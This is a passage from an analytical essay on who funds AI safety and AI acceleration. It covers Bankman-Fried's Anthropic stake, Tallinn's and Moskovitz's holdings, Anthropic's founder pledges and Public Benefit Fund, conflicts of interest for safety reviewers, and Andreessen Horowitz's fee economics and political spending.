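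A federal appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction on 12 June 2026. He had applied for a presidential pardon the same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026), but President Trump had publicly ruled one out. In September he asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that FTX always had enough assets to repay its customers and that the trial judge wrongly kept the jury from hearing this, according to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026). A 2025 Supreme Court ruling, *Kousisis v. United States*, makes his appeal harder because it held that a person can commit wire fraud without intending to cause the victim a net loss. Without a pardon or a successful appeal, he can expect to leave prison in 2044.

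### The stake in Anthropic

The asset he most regrets losing is a stake in the AI company Anthropic. In late 2021 he invested $500 million for 13.5 percent of the company, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026). He and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had mutual acquaintances and both feared powerful AI. The shares carried no votes, so they gave him little formal control. Alameda paid for them, and its money included deposits taken from FTX's customers.

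The estate sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.34 billion. The buyers included the Ford Foundation, Bankman-Fried's old employer Jane Street, and a fund linked to Mubadala, an investment company owned by Abu Dhabi. Anthropic issued many new shares to other investors, which would have shrunk the stake to about 2.5 percent by the time the company listed on the stock market in November 2026. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its debut, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL, so the stake would have been worth around $37 billion, about 28 times what the estate got for it and 74 times what Alameda paid.

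Bankman-Fried treats this gain as proof that FTX could have repaid everyone if given more time. But customers had a right to their money when they asked for it, and at that point the shares could have covered only a small part of the missing $8 billion. Even at the 2024 price, they would have covered only about a sixth. The appeals court held that he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their deposits to Alameda, whatever he believed about repaying them. Judge Kaplan compared him to a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and wins, according to Head Topics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake*, a digest compiled partly by AI from other outlets' reports.

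Most customers had recovered all or nearly all of their claims by March 2026. But the estate set those claims at their dollar value on the day FTX failed, so the customers whose money bought the shares received none of the later gain, as Dagens PS's *Bedragaren satsade kundernas pengar på Anthropic. Förlorade 372 miljarder* points out. At the listing price, the stake would have paid for more than 70 years of AI safety philanthropy at the 2025 rate.

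### What EA leaders knew

Time magazine reported in March 2023 that former colleagues had warned prominent effective altruists about Bankman-Fried years before the collapse. Several of Alameda's early staff, including its co-founder Tara Mac Aulay, had left in 2018 after a dispute with him. They complained of poor record-keeping, reckless trading and dishonesty. Time's sources said that MacAskill was among the leaders who heard these complaints. He nevertheless advised the Future Fund, and in March 2022 he vouched for Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, who was thinking of buying Twitter.

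When FTX collapsed, four months before the Time article, MacAskill said that he had trusted Bankman-Fried and felt betrayed, and he pointed to earlier writings in which he had rejected doing harm for a good end. Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz, which held dozens of interviews, read tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known of the fraud. Others had also missed it, including Sequoia Capital, a venture firm that lost more than $200 million on FTX.

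The Mintz inquiry's findings are a better defense against the charge of complicity than against the charge of carelessness. Effective Ventures commissioned the inquiry and has not published the full findings. It also concedes that knowledge of a crime isn't the only concern. People who had heard that Bankman-Fried was dishonest and kept poor records had reason to keep some distance from his money, even if they didn't suspect theft.

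The British regulator found that it was sometimes unclear whether two trustees of Effective Ventures' British charity were acting for the charity or for its donor. One was the chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and the other was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. Until October 2022 the charity did not require new trustees to disclose conflicts of interest. The regulator found no evidence that either man had acted against the charity's interests, and it praised the other trustees for protecting the money after the collapse. Both men resigned during the inquiry.

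### The movement without its patron

The organisations closest to Bankman-Fried suffered most. The Future Fund closed, and Guarding Against Pandemics, a lobbying group run by his brother Gabe, lost its leader and its main source of money. Effective Ventures decided to break up and let its projects become independent charities. Its British arm planned to close, and it sold a manor house near Oxford at a loss of £10.7 million, according to Protos' *FTX-linked Effective Ventures sells UK manor at $14.5M loss*. But the charity had bought the house mainly with money from Open Philanthropy, and it said the break-up would make the movement more resilient, so neither the sale nor the break-up can be explained simply by the loss of FTX's money.

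Many AI safety groups found other donors. Lightcone ran out of cash in early 2023, closed its shared offices in Berkeley and stayed in the red until about the third quarter, but it kept its conference venue and later appealed to the wider community for funds. Longview Philanthropy had received $17.9 million from the Future Fund, according to The Stanford Review, a student newspaper hostile to EA, and still became one of the field's larger funders. Redwood Research, another grantee according to the same article, also had money from Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. Giving by Tallinn's fund and its sister programme rose by $24 million in 2023, slightly more than the Future Fund had given to AI by early summer 2022. The replacement money covered a much smaller share of what Bankman-Fried had planned to give.

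Effective altruists kept worrying about AI after Bankman-Fried stopped paying them. Some retreat would have been likely if their views had depended on his money, but none is visible in what they funded or studied. Two other things could also have sustained their interest. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt, which gave many people a new reason to take AI seriously. The remaining donors also shared Bankman-Fried's concern, so researchers who wanted to keep their salaries had no reason to change subjects. The collapse is good evidence that the movement's interest in AI did not depend on him, but it can't show what would happen if all the large safety donors left or the largest of them changed his mind.

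Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the animal welfare charity Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. This has been hard to do in AI safety, since most of its philanthropic money still comes through Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours was one of the projects that Effective Ventures set out to make independent, and The Stanford Review reports that Coefficient is its largest donor.

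## Safety donors who own part of an AI company

Two other safety donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic before Bankman-Fried did, at a much lower price. Unlike his shares, theirs did not end up in bankruptcy proceedings. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, Tallinn's stake alone was worth about 30 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025.

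### Why Tallinn invested

Tallinn began to worry about AI in March 2009, after a four-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. He then invested some of his Skype money in the companies whose work worried him. He told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". He was an early backer and board member of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014.

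The argument depends on what would have happened without Tallinn. If a company can raise $100 million from ordinary venture capitalists, a worried investor who supplies the money instead changes who owns the company but doesn't speed it up. Tallinn tried to make sure this was true of Anthropic. Before he led its Series A, the first large round of outside investment, he asked Dario Amodei to look for competing offers from venture capital firms, according to Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna*. The round raised $124 million in 2021. Moskovitz took part through Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), according to NDTV Profit. Reports differ on whether the company was then worth $461 million or $623 million.

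Competing offers can't solve every problem with this plan. A venture capitalist who loses a place in one AI company can still invest the money in another. Tallinn also worried that an extra laboratory would intensify the race. He told Semafor that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation".

He hoped to get influence in return. He has said that he invests in AI companies to be around and talk to people, according to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*. He didn't take a seat on Anthropic's board himself, but he argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom he trusted to represent his worries.

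By 2023 Tallinn had concluded that "Plan A failed". The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had published an open letter asking AI developers to pause for six months, and neither Anthropic nor the other laboratories he had funded signed it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn complained that people at the laboratories were worried in private but avoided any public step that would address the problem. He still thought Anthropic was far more careful than its rivals, but he wasn't sure that anyone should be building such AI systems. He wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train them.

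Later events support his verdict. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026, according to its S-1, the filing the American regulator requires before a stock market listing. Tallinn's investment of about $60 million was 0.04 percent of that, so money from less worried investors came in anyway.

His shares don't give him much control either. The seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to the filing described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Tallinn can't outvote them on those matters, though they may share many of his concerns.

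The investment did change who profited. People familiar with the deal told CNBC that Tallinn had not expected it to make money, according to NDTV Profit. If he gives the proceeds away, they could do far more for AI safety than his shareholding has.

### What the stakes are worth

Forbes estimates that Tallinn owns 1.15 percent of Anthropic, according to CzechCrunch. He bought his shares through his investment company, Metaplanet, in the Series A and in the next round, which Bankman-Fried's Alameda led. The shares were worth $15.6 billion at the listing price of $83 each, about 260 times what he had paid.

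These figures don't seem to fit together, since 1.15 percent of $1.5 trillion is about $17 billion. The likely explanation is that the percentage dates from before the listing. Ámbito gives 1.15 percent as Tallinn's stake after a private funding round in May 2026, when Anthropic was worth $965 billion and his part of it $11.1 billion. The share counts bear this out:

1. At $83 each, $15.6 billion is about 188 million shares. If that was 1.15 percent of the company, Anthropic had roughly 16.3 billion shares before it listed.
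2. Anthropic raised $81 billion from the public and another $26 billion in a separate sale to selected investors, according to ERR News' *Estonian investors unable to subscribe to Anthropic IPO shares*. If both groups paid $83, it issued about 1.3 billion new shares.
3. The total of 17.6 billion shares was worth $1.46 trillion, which newspapers rounded to $1.5 trillion. Tallinn's 188 million shares were then about 1.07 percent of the company.

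The stake's value has changed a lot since then. Trading opened on 19 November at $111.50 a share, which made Tallinn's stake worth about $21 billion, and closed that day at $97.17. Five days later the price fell below $83. Tallinn's exact holding isn't public, so the $21 billion figure relies on an estimate of how many shares he owns. *Anthropicu IPO kasvatas Jaan Tallinna vara üle 15 miljardi* (2026), from the Estonian business daily Äripäev, notes that estimates of the holding differ by billions of euros, and puts his total wealth at about €15.5 billion when Anthropic listed. Äripäev's 2024 list of rich Estonians had put his wealth at €474 million, according to its article *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025).

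Tallinn can't spend this money yet. Ámbito reports that some shareholders with more than 0.5 percent of Anthropic have to wait up to a year to sell.

In 2025 Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their shares into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally, a spokesperson told the New York Times, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL. The nonprofit's name is undisclosed.

The size of their stake can be estimated only roughly. Tallinn's return of 260 times is an average across the Series A and a later, more expensive round, so money invested in the Series A alone must have done better. Every $10 million that Moskovitz put into the Series A would therefore have been worth at least $2.6 billion at the listing price. Even a modest part of that $124 million round could have produced a sum comparable to the more than $5 billion that Good Ventures has given away since 2011.

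### The founders' pledges

Much more money may come from Anthropic's seven founders, who have all promised to give away 80 percent of their equity. That 80 percent was worth $112 billion at the listing price, which implies that together they own about $140 billion of shares, or $20 billion each on average. If they kept the promise and 1 percent of the pledged money went to AI safety each year, the field would receive $1.1 billion annually, more than twice what it received from all philanthropists in 2025.

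The pledges are voluntary and the founders can revoke them, as Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* points out. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

The sum also depends on Anthropic's share price. In early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, the same pledges were worth $37.8 billion, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Coefficient Giving, which stands to advise some of these new donors, is the newsletter's main funder.

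### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic has also set aside 5 percent of its shares, nearly 850 million, for a new Public Benefit Fund. They are worth about $71 billion at the listing price. The fund might give to charities, pay particular groups of people directly or help workers whom AI has harmed. *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, by Sultan and Shah, reports that the fund may not use its shares for lobbying or political donations, although Anthropic itself spends money on politics.

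Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent of the company's shares to the fund each time the company's value rises by half. The first such threshold is $124.50 a share, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting. If the price reached that level and the board agreed, the fund would own 7 percent of a company worth 1.5 times as much. The fund would then be worth 2.1 times what it was at the listing (1.5 × 7 ÷ 5), or about $148 billion. People who hope to receive money from the fund therefore have a stronger interest in Anthropic's growth than ordinary shareholders do.

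Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so it keeps control of the shares it sets aside, which it would lose by giving them to an independent charity. But the shares carry no votes unless the fund sells them, so Anthropic's managers can't use them to outvote other shareholders.

Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but said he wouldn't get too excited until he saw evidence of what it did, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, said Anthropic was "playing games". Anthropic had not yet explained how it would govern the fund when the two men commented in October 2026.

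### Gifts from employees

Anthropic's employees can pledge shares to charities of their choice. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each one pledged by newer employees. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports that about half of the staff take part. The company had about 5,300 employees in September 2026.

The S-1 reserves more than 550 million shares to match pledges that employees made before 30 September. TechCrunch estimates that these pledges could be worth about $23 billion and the company's contribution about $53 billion. The company would add $2.30 for every dollar from staff, which suggests about two thirds of the pledged money comes from the longer-serving employees. Employees can't donate most of the pledged money yet, because many of them may not sell or give away most of their shares until spring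 2027.

Anthropic employees who pledge more to charity also get more say in how the company is run. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has helped direct Tallinn's grants as a recommender, describes the arrangement in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Employees hold a special class of share that has no financial value but carries votes on certain questions, almost entirely in proportion to their pledges. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no claim on Anthropic's profits, elects most of the company's directors, but founders and employees acting together can overrule it.

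Some of this money will probably go to AI safety and other causes that effective altruists favour. UA.News reports that TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest this. The Financial Times counted more than 60 current and former employees who have promised at least 10 percent of their income through Giving What We Can, an EA group, according to Dagens PS. But one founder plans to give to the Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. Daniela Amodei has talked about disease research and sharing the prosperity that AI may bring.

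Anthropic works with companies that run donor-advised funds, so the public may never learn which employees funded what. The money can also stay in these funds for years.

### What a favourable rule would be worth

Suppose a new safety rule raised Anthropic's value by 1 percent, perhaps because its smaller rivals could not afford to comply. Someone with $15 billion of shares would gain $150 million. At $83 a share, the actual holdings would gain the following amounts.

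| Holder | Value, $ billion | Gain from a 1% rise |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | 15.6 | $156 million |
| The seven founders | 140 | $1.4 billion, of which $1.1 billion is pledged |
| Public Benefit Fund | 71 | $710 million |
| Employee gifts and matching | 66 | $660 million |

The last row scales TechCrunch's estimate down to the listing price, assuming that employees keep their promises. Tallinn's gain would be more than four times everything the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025. The founders' pledges, the Public Benefit Fund and the employee programme would together gain about $2.5 billion for good causes, five times what philanthropists gave to AI safety that year.

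If a charity owned the $15 billion of shares, the charity would gain the $150 million and the donor could no longer spend it on themselves. A donor who controls the charity, or whose advice it normally follows, could still decide who receives the extra money, but one with no say over an independent board would gain nothing except perhaps satisfaction. If the charity has sold the shares and bought a broad mix of investments, the rule makes almost no difference to anyone involved.

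Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer of Anthropic shares to a nonprofit is therefore a good answer to the charge that they are enriching themselves, but a weaker one to the charge that they have an interest in Anthropic's success. The nonprofit's name is undisclosed, so outsiders can't check who directs it or whether it still holds the shares.

The couple had also planned to give away most of their money, so private spending was probably never their main reason to care about the value of their shares. Another $150 million hardly changes a billionaire's life, but a charity can use it to hire hundreds of researchers. For a committed donor, most of the temptation therefore remains after the shares move to a charity.

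Some safety rules would probably lower Anthropic's value, however, including the cap on computing power that Tallinn proposed in 2023. If the cap reduced the share price by a fifth, he would lose about $3.1 billion, some 90 times what he appears to have given in his fund's main round in 2026. Moskovitz gave $480,000 in the same round to PauseAI Global, whose main demand would hurt every leading AI company. Both men have paid for work that threatens investments held by them or their charity.

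Tallinn also has a reason to care about safety that is unrelated to share prices. In 2020 he estimated a one-in-six chance that humanity would not survive the century, in which case his money would be no use to him.

A sceptic can reply that asking for a pause costs a shareholder nothing if no government is likely to order one. Milder rules, such as compulsory testing, are more likely to pass, and a company the size of Anthropic can absorb their cost more easily than a start-up can. A donor's support for a pause is decent evidence of sincerity, but his shares may still affect which of the more realistic rules he prefers.

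### Overseers who depend on the overseen

Anthropic's employees could also end up paying the people who check the company's work. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models. The new version recommends that leading AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires these bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic.

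Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision and is married to Daniela Amodei, pointed out a difficulty on the forum LessWrong: many Anthropic employees belong to the social world of AI safety and "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might serve as reviewers. Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, quotes the remark and mentions METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, as one possible reviewer. Such a group might depend on donations from Anthropic's staff even if it owned no Anthropic shares.

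Suppose a reviewer finds a serious flaw in a new model and expects the news to lower Anthropic's value by 1 percent. The founders' pledged money would shrink by $1.1 billion, and the employees' promised gifts by several hundred million dollars. The reviewer could feel pressure even if nobody at Anthropic made a threat, because the reviewer could work out who would lose money. That pressure would be stronger if the reviewer hoped to grow, since most of the new money in the field might come from the same people.

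Effective altruists have raised a similar concern about advocacy. One EA Forum user, quoted by Transformer, predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and would favour charities whose work suits their employers. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. Moskovitz's gift to PauseAI Global, a separate organisation, is evidence against a general ban on funding such groups, although it is tiny compared with Coefficient's grants for technical research. Coefficient may simply think that a campaign for a pause is unlikely to work.

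Karnofsky defends the kind of work that Elmore's critics in the industry prefer, which is helping companies take more measures that reduce risk without slowing them down, presumably because companies are more likely to adopt such measures. This strategy is reasonable if nobody can slow AI down anyway. But it is also the one that an employee with valuable shares would find most comfortable, and critics call the argument for it motivated reasoning. The argument could be right even if the people making it benefit from it, so the best test is for researchers whom Anthropic's staff don't pay to examine it.

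A more hopeful reply is that the new money will come from many people. If some 2,600 employees choose their own charities, no single donor could punish a group for an unwelcome report the way a foundation that supplies most of its budget could. Cameron Meyer Shorb of Wild Animal Initiative told the Associated Press that he expects midsize donors to have an outsize role. Alexander Berger also sees plenty of room for other funders and doesn't expect Coefficient to be overwhelmingly dominant. Gifts from employees could make a safety group that now relies on Coefficient less dependent on it.

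But these donors share an employer, and most of their wealth is in the same shares. A fall in Anthropic's share price would hurt them all at once, and a harsh report on the company could offend many of them. A reviewer of the company would have a safer source of money in two thousand teachers or doctors than in two thousand of its employees.

The danger is smaller than it was with Bankman-Fried in one respect. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity group SecureBio and has donated to Transformer's publisher, told the newsletter that charities would not have to return gifts of legitimately earned shares even if the AI industry collapsed. A reviewer could therefore take several years' funding at once and worry less about losing its donors afterwards. It could also refuse gifts from the staff of any company it assesses, but it would then have to raise the money elsewhere. The largest alternative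 is still Coefficient Giving, whose main donors put their own Anthropic shares into a nonprofit that the public can't identify.

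## How venture investors back accelerationism

No grantmaker seems to have adopted the e/acc name, so accelerationism has no counterpart to Coefficient Giving. Its rich sympathisers mostly buy shares in technology companies, and some also pay for publicity, policy staff and political campaigns, often through their firms. Unlike donors, these investors hope to profit, so it is hard to tell whether they are paying to promote an idea or to make money.

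### The forms of support

Some venture investors have backed effective accelerationism by endorsing it publicly, which costs them nothing. Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up programme Y Combinator, both added "e/acc" to their social media profiles. Andreessen's manifesto also brought similar ideas to a much larger audience. This publicity probably helped the movement more than money could have, because the movement had little to spend money on.

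Most of the money goes into shares. The clearest case of investors funding an e/acc founder is Guillaume Verdon's chip company, Extropic, which raised $14.1 million in 2023. Those investors received part of the company, and may have invested only because they liked the chips. Most start-ups that accelerationist investors fund have no link to the movement. Speedrun, a training programme at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), invests up to $1 million in each new company, according to Not Boring's *a16z*. The essay is admiring, and its author once advised the firm's cryptocurrency arm and has Andreessen as an investor in his own fund. Founders don't need any view on AI risk to take the money, although many of them will use it in ways that speed up AI.

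Venture investors rarely give grants, but in 2023 a16z began giving them to small teams of open-source developers, who publish AI software for anyone to use and change. The firm took no shares in return, and the size of the grants isn't public. One went to developers of vLLM, software that makes AI models cheaper to run. In January 2026 a16z co-led a $150 million investment in Inferact, a company that several of vLLM's developers had started.

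The firm also has its own media team. Andreessen Horowitz's *What is New Media in 2026* lists an X account with a million followers, a daily newsletter with a quarter of a million subscribers and podcasts with a million downloads a month, but gives no budget. The team films product launches, edits founders' essays and runs fellowships, some of which bring more than 90 people to Carmel, California, for a couple of days. Most of this is marketing to win customers, staff and investors for the firm's companies, but the same channels also carry the partners' opinions. In April 2026 Andreessen appeared on one to discuss a new round-the-clock media network on X and how internet media is changing politics, according to Andreessen Horowitz's *Marc Andreessen* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz's control over its newsletter is clear because the firm owns it, whereas readers are left wondering how much influence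 Coefficient Giving has over the outside publishers it pays, such as Tarbell.

Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm hired Collin McCune as head of government affairs in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. McCune now leads this work for the whole firm. Not Boring reports that the firm has a permanent presence in Washington and is pressing for one federal AI standard in place of differing state laws. In April 2025 the firm and Y Combinator helped launch the American Innovators Network, a coalition that represents start-ups. The firm reported spending no more than a few million dollars a year on federal lobbying through 2025. It has put far more into elections, joining other investors to back a $100 million network meant to influence AI regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Andreessen Horowitz's massive funding round signals a shift* (2026).

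The order of events suggests that a16z built its political operation to protect its cryptocurrency investments and later used it for AI. Verdon's e/acc movement may have given the partners words for what they wanted, but they had a business reason to seek influence in Washington before the movement was well known.

### How a venture firm earns its money

A venture firm mostly invests other people's money. "Limited partners", such as university endowments and pension funds, promise money to a fund. The firm uses that money to buy shares in young companies, then sells the shares years later and passes on the proceeds. The firm's partners usually add some money of their own. Andreessen and Horowitz planned to put $15 million into their first fund, which they hoped would reach $250 million.

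The firm charges a management fee, commonly about 2 percent a year of the money investors have promised, whether or not the investments do well. It also keeps a share of any profit, commonly 20 percent, called carried interest or "carry".

Suppose a $1 billion fund charges a 2 percent annual fee and takes 20 percent of the profit as carry. Fees total $200 million over ten years, so the firm invests the other $800 million at the start. The holdings triple, and the firm sells them for $2.4 billion at the end of the tenth year. The limited partners paid in $1 billion, so the profit is $1.4 billion and the firm's carry is $280 million.

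Now suppose a licensing rule makes the companies wait for permission to release their products, so they reach the same value two years later. The limited partners pay the fee for two more years, on top of the original $1 billion. The last column shows what happens if the delay also lets rivals catch up and the holdings only double.

| | Triple in 10 years | Triple in 12 years | Double in 12 years |
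|---|---|---|---|
| Sale price, $ million | 2,400 | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| Fees, $ million | 200 | 240 | 240 |
| Profit, $ million | 1,400 | 1,360 | 560 |
| Carry, $ million | 280 | 272 | 112 |
| Firm's total income, $ million | 480 | 512 | 352 |
| Limited partners' yearly return | 8.6% | 6.9% | 3.4% |

The delay alone cuts the limited partners' yearly return by a fifth, but the firm collects $32 million more because the extra fees outweigh the smaller carry. The firm does wait longer for the carry, however. If it discounts future income at 10 percent a year, the delay lowers the value of its total income at the outset from $231 million to $223 million, about 3 percent. Many real funds cut their fees in later years, so an actual firm would probably lose more. It would also find it harder to raise its next fund after returning 6.9 percent a year.

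A fall in the final value does much more damage than a delay. When the holdings double instead of tripling, the sale price drops by a third, but the carry drops by 60 percent from its original level because the firm takes its share only from the profit. A venture firm therefore has a moderate reason to oppose a rule that only slows its companies down, a very strong reason to oppose one that might lower their final value, and a strong reason to favor one that raises it.

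A venture firm normally pays its staff out of the fees it charges investors, and a16z's staff include McCune's team. Wesleyan University's endowment has invested in 29 of a16z's funds, so it is probably helping to pay for the campaign against state AI laws, even if people at Wesleyan support those laws.

### The size of a16z and its AI holdings

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) opened in 2009 with a $300 million fund. It managed $56 billion at the end of 2023, and in March 2026 it reported $106 billion, according to Newcomer's *Two Huge Exits Show the Power of a16z’s Megafund Model*. The official measure of assets under management includes money that limited partners have promised but not yet paid, and gains that exist only on paper.

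Andreessen Horowitz raised more than $15 billion in January 2026. Nearly half went to a "growth" fund for more mature start-ups. Two funds that invest in AI applications and infrastructure got $1.7 billion each, and about $1.2 billion went to defence and other technology that serves the national interest. In August the firm raised another $1.1 billion for AI hardware such as chips and robots (Deutscher, *Andreessen Horowitz raises $1.1B AI infrastructure fund for chips, robots and more*, 2026). Days later it brought the growth fund to $8.5 billion, according to *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform* (George and Raghuram, 2026). George and Raghuram, both partners at the firm, wrote that they saw no upper limit to the demand for turning computing power into business results.

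a16z's fee terms are private, but a 2 percent fee on the $15 billion would bring in $300 million a year, not much less than the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. This comparison somewhat overstates a16z's spending power, because the fees also have to cover more than 500 employees and their offices.

In January 2026 a16z held stakes in ten of the fifteen most valuable private companies, according to Not Boring. These included OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI, the driverless taxi company Waymo, and Databricks, which sells data and AI software. Databricks made up 23 percent of the total value of the firm's funds. In 2025 a16z also led a $2 billion investment in Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI staff founded, and it is one of the main backers of the French developer Mistral.

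The firm doesn't choose its investments strictly by ideology. Another of the ten was Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded to build a machine more intelligent than people without losing control of it. Anthropic, the leading AI company with the closest ties to the safety donors, was not among the ten, so a rule that hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic would cost a16z money.

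Two sales in August 2026 show how much the firm can earn from AI. The rocket company SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes an AI coding assistant, for $60 billion in stock, and the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, for around $8 billion. The firm had invested about $320 million in the two start-ups, and the deals valued its stakes at more than $8 billion, at least 25 times what it had invested. If the funds at least broke even on their other investments, a 20 percent carry (the firm's cut of the profits) on these gains would be about $1.5 billion, three times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025.

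a16z also needs such windfalls. Newcomer obtained data showing that most of the funds the firm raised after 2016 had paid their limited partners little cash by the end of 2024. Anne Martin, who runs Wesleyan's investments, told Not Boring that if a $1.6 billion fund owns 8 percent of a company when it is sold, the company must be worth $20 billion for the fund just to get its original money back. Dozens of modest successes would not be enough for a fund that size. a16z has most at stake in rules that would limit the largest AI companies, even though it campaigns in the name of small ones.

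### The firm's stated reasons

Horowitz (2023), in *Politics and the Future*, announced that Andreessen Horowitz would support political candidates for the first time. He called the partners "non-partisan, one issue voters" who would back anyone in favour of an optimistic future with technology and oppose anyone who wanted to "choke off important technologies". *Parsing the Political Project of Techno Optimism*, published by Tech Policy Press, points out that Andreessen already had a long history of political donations, so at most the firm's involvement was new.

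Horowitz accepted some regulation. He credited the internet rules of the 1990s with helping an industry grow while protecting consumers, and agreed that AI must operate within the law. But he opposed regulating "math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and safety advocates often propose stricter rules for models trained with more than a set number of them. Horowitz's approach would let the state punish harm after an AI system has caused it, but would rule out the cap on computing power that Jaan Tallinn wants and most other attempts to control a dangerous model before anyone uses it.

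In *The Little Tech Agenda*, a fuller statement published in July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) named bad government policy as the greatest threat to "Little Tech", their term for start-ups. They argued that large companies use politics to protect themselves with rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. This argument is close to Stigler's theory, and it is a serious one, because a compliance lawyer takes up a far larger share of a ten-person company's budget than of Google's. The two men offered to work with undecided politicians and promised to fight for start-ups with all their resources.

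Several of Andreessen and Horowitz's complaints fit the interests of venture firms better than those of start-ups in general. They objected to regulators blocking large companies from buying small ones. These purchases make Big Tech bigger, but they are also one of the main ways venture funds make money. They also wrote that a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains (increases in the value of assets the owner has not yet sold) would "absolutely kill" start-ups and venture capital. The proposal applied to households worth more than $100 million, so it would also have raised the tax bills of people like Andreessen and Horowitz.

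Cryptocurrency is another awkward case, because Horowitz asked in his 2023 statement for "clear regulation to eliminate bad actors" in that industry. Such regulation would help respectable cryptocurrency companies, including those a16z owns, win customers' trust. The request is reasonable, but it means the firm judges rules partly by how they would affect its business.

Not Boring defends the firm's politics by pointing to this same interest, arguing that if a16z is to earn back what its limited partners have invested, "staying out of politics is no longer an option". The firm makes its money from new companies, so it has a strong reason to keep markets open to them. This argument was better when the firm owned mostly new companies. Now that it holds shares in OpenAI and other leading developers, it would also gain if later competitors struggled. According to a Bloomberg report that Newcomer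 cites, the Justice Department is investigating a16z because its partners sit on the boards of two competing companies, Databricks and Fivetran.

Andreessen Horowitz's portfolio also gives it a stake in consumer law. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026) surveys 18 of the firm's investments for The Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies. They include a network of fake social media accounts that post AI-made advertisements, companion apps that the survey connects to suicide, and gambling platforms that try to get around existing law. The survey selects the worst of more than a thousand investments, so it is poor evidence about the firm's typical company. It does show that the firm could lose money from ordinary consumer protection as well as from rules about runaway AI.

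### Believers, allies and ordinary investors

Some of the people who fund fast AI development are believers who profess e/acc. Others are political allies who want the same light rules for other reasons, and the rest are ordinary investors who only want a return.

Andreessen is the clearest believer, judging by his profile and his manifesto. Tan adopted the label too, but it doesn't seem to commit him to much. In 2024 he told the Economic Club of Washington that some AI regulation was probably necessary.

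Horowitz is better described as an ally of accelerationism. His political writing is about start-ups, American leadership and the harm that bad rules can do, and it doesn't rely on Verdon's physics or any claim about the destiny of the universe. He and Andreessen share a firm and a political programme, so the difference between them matters little to a legislator.

Greg Brockman, Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale are also allies, and all three have given money to the political network that a16z backs. Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in late 2025 that he and his wife made their political gifts to support policies that advance American innovation. Conway, one of Silicon Valley's best-known early-stage investors, runs SV Angel, which organised a 2024 open letter urging people to build and use AI widely while reducing its risks. Many safety donors could have signed it. Lonsdale, who co-founded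 the data company Palantir and runs the venture firm 8VC, is included mainly because of his donations. None of the three is known for calling himself an effective accelerationist, and funding the network is not enough to show that a donor is one.

Ordinary investors supply most of the capital. David Clark, who invests in a16z's funds for the firm VenCap, told Not Boring that his firm is happy with funds that consistently return three times its money and sometimes five times. An investor like him can finance the growth of AI on a huge scale without having a view on how fast it should happen.

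### Patrons or investors

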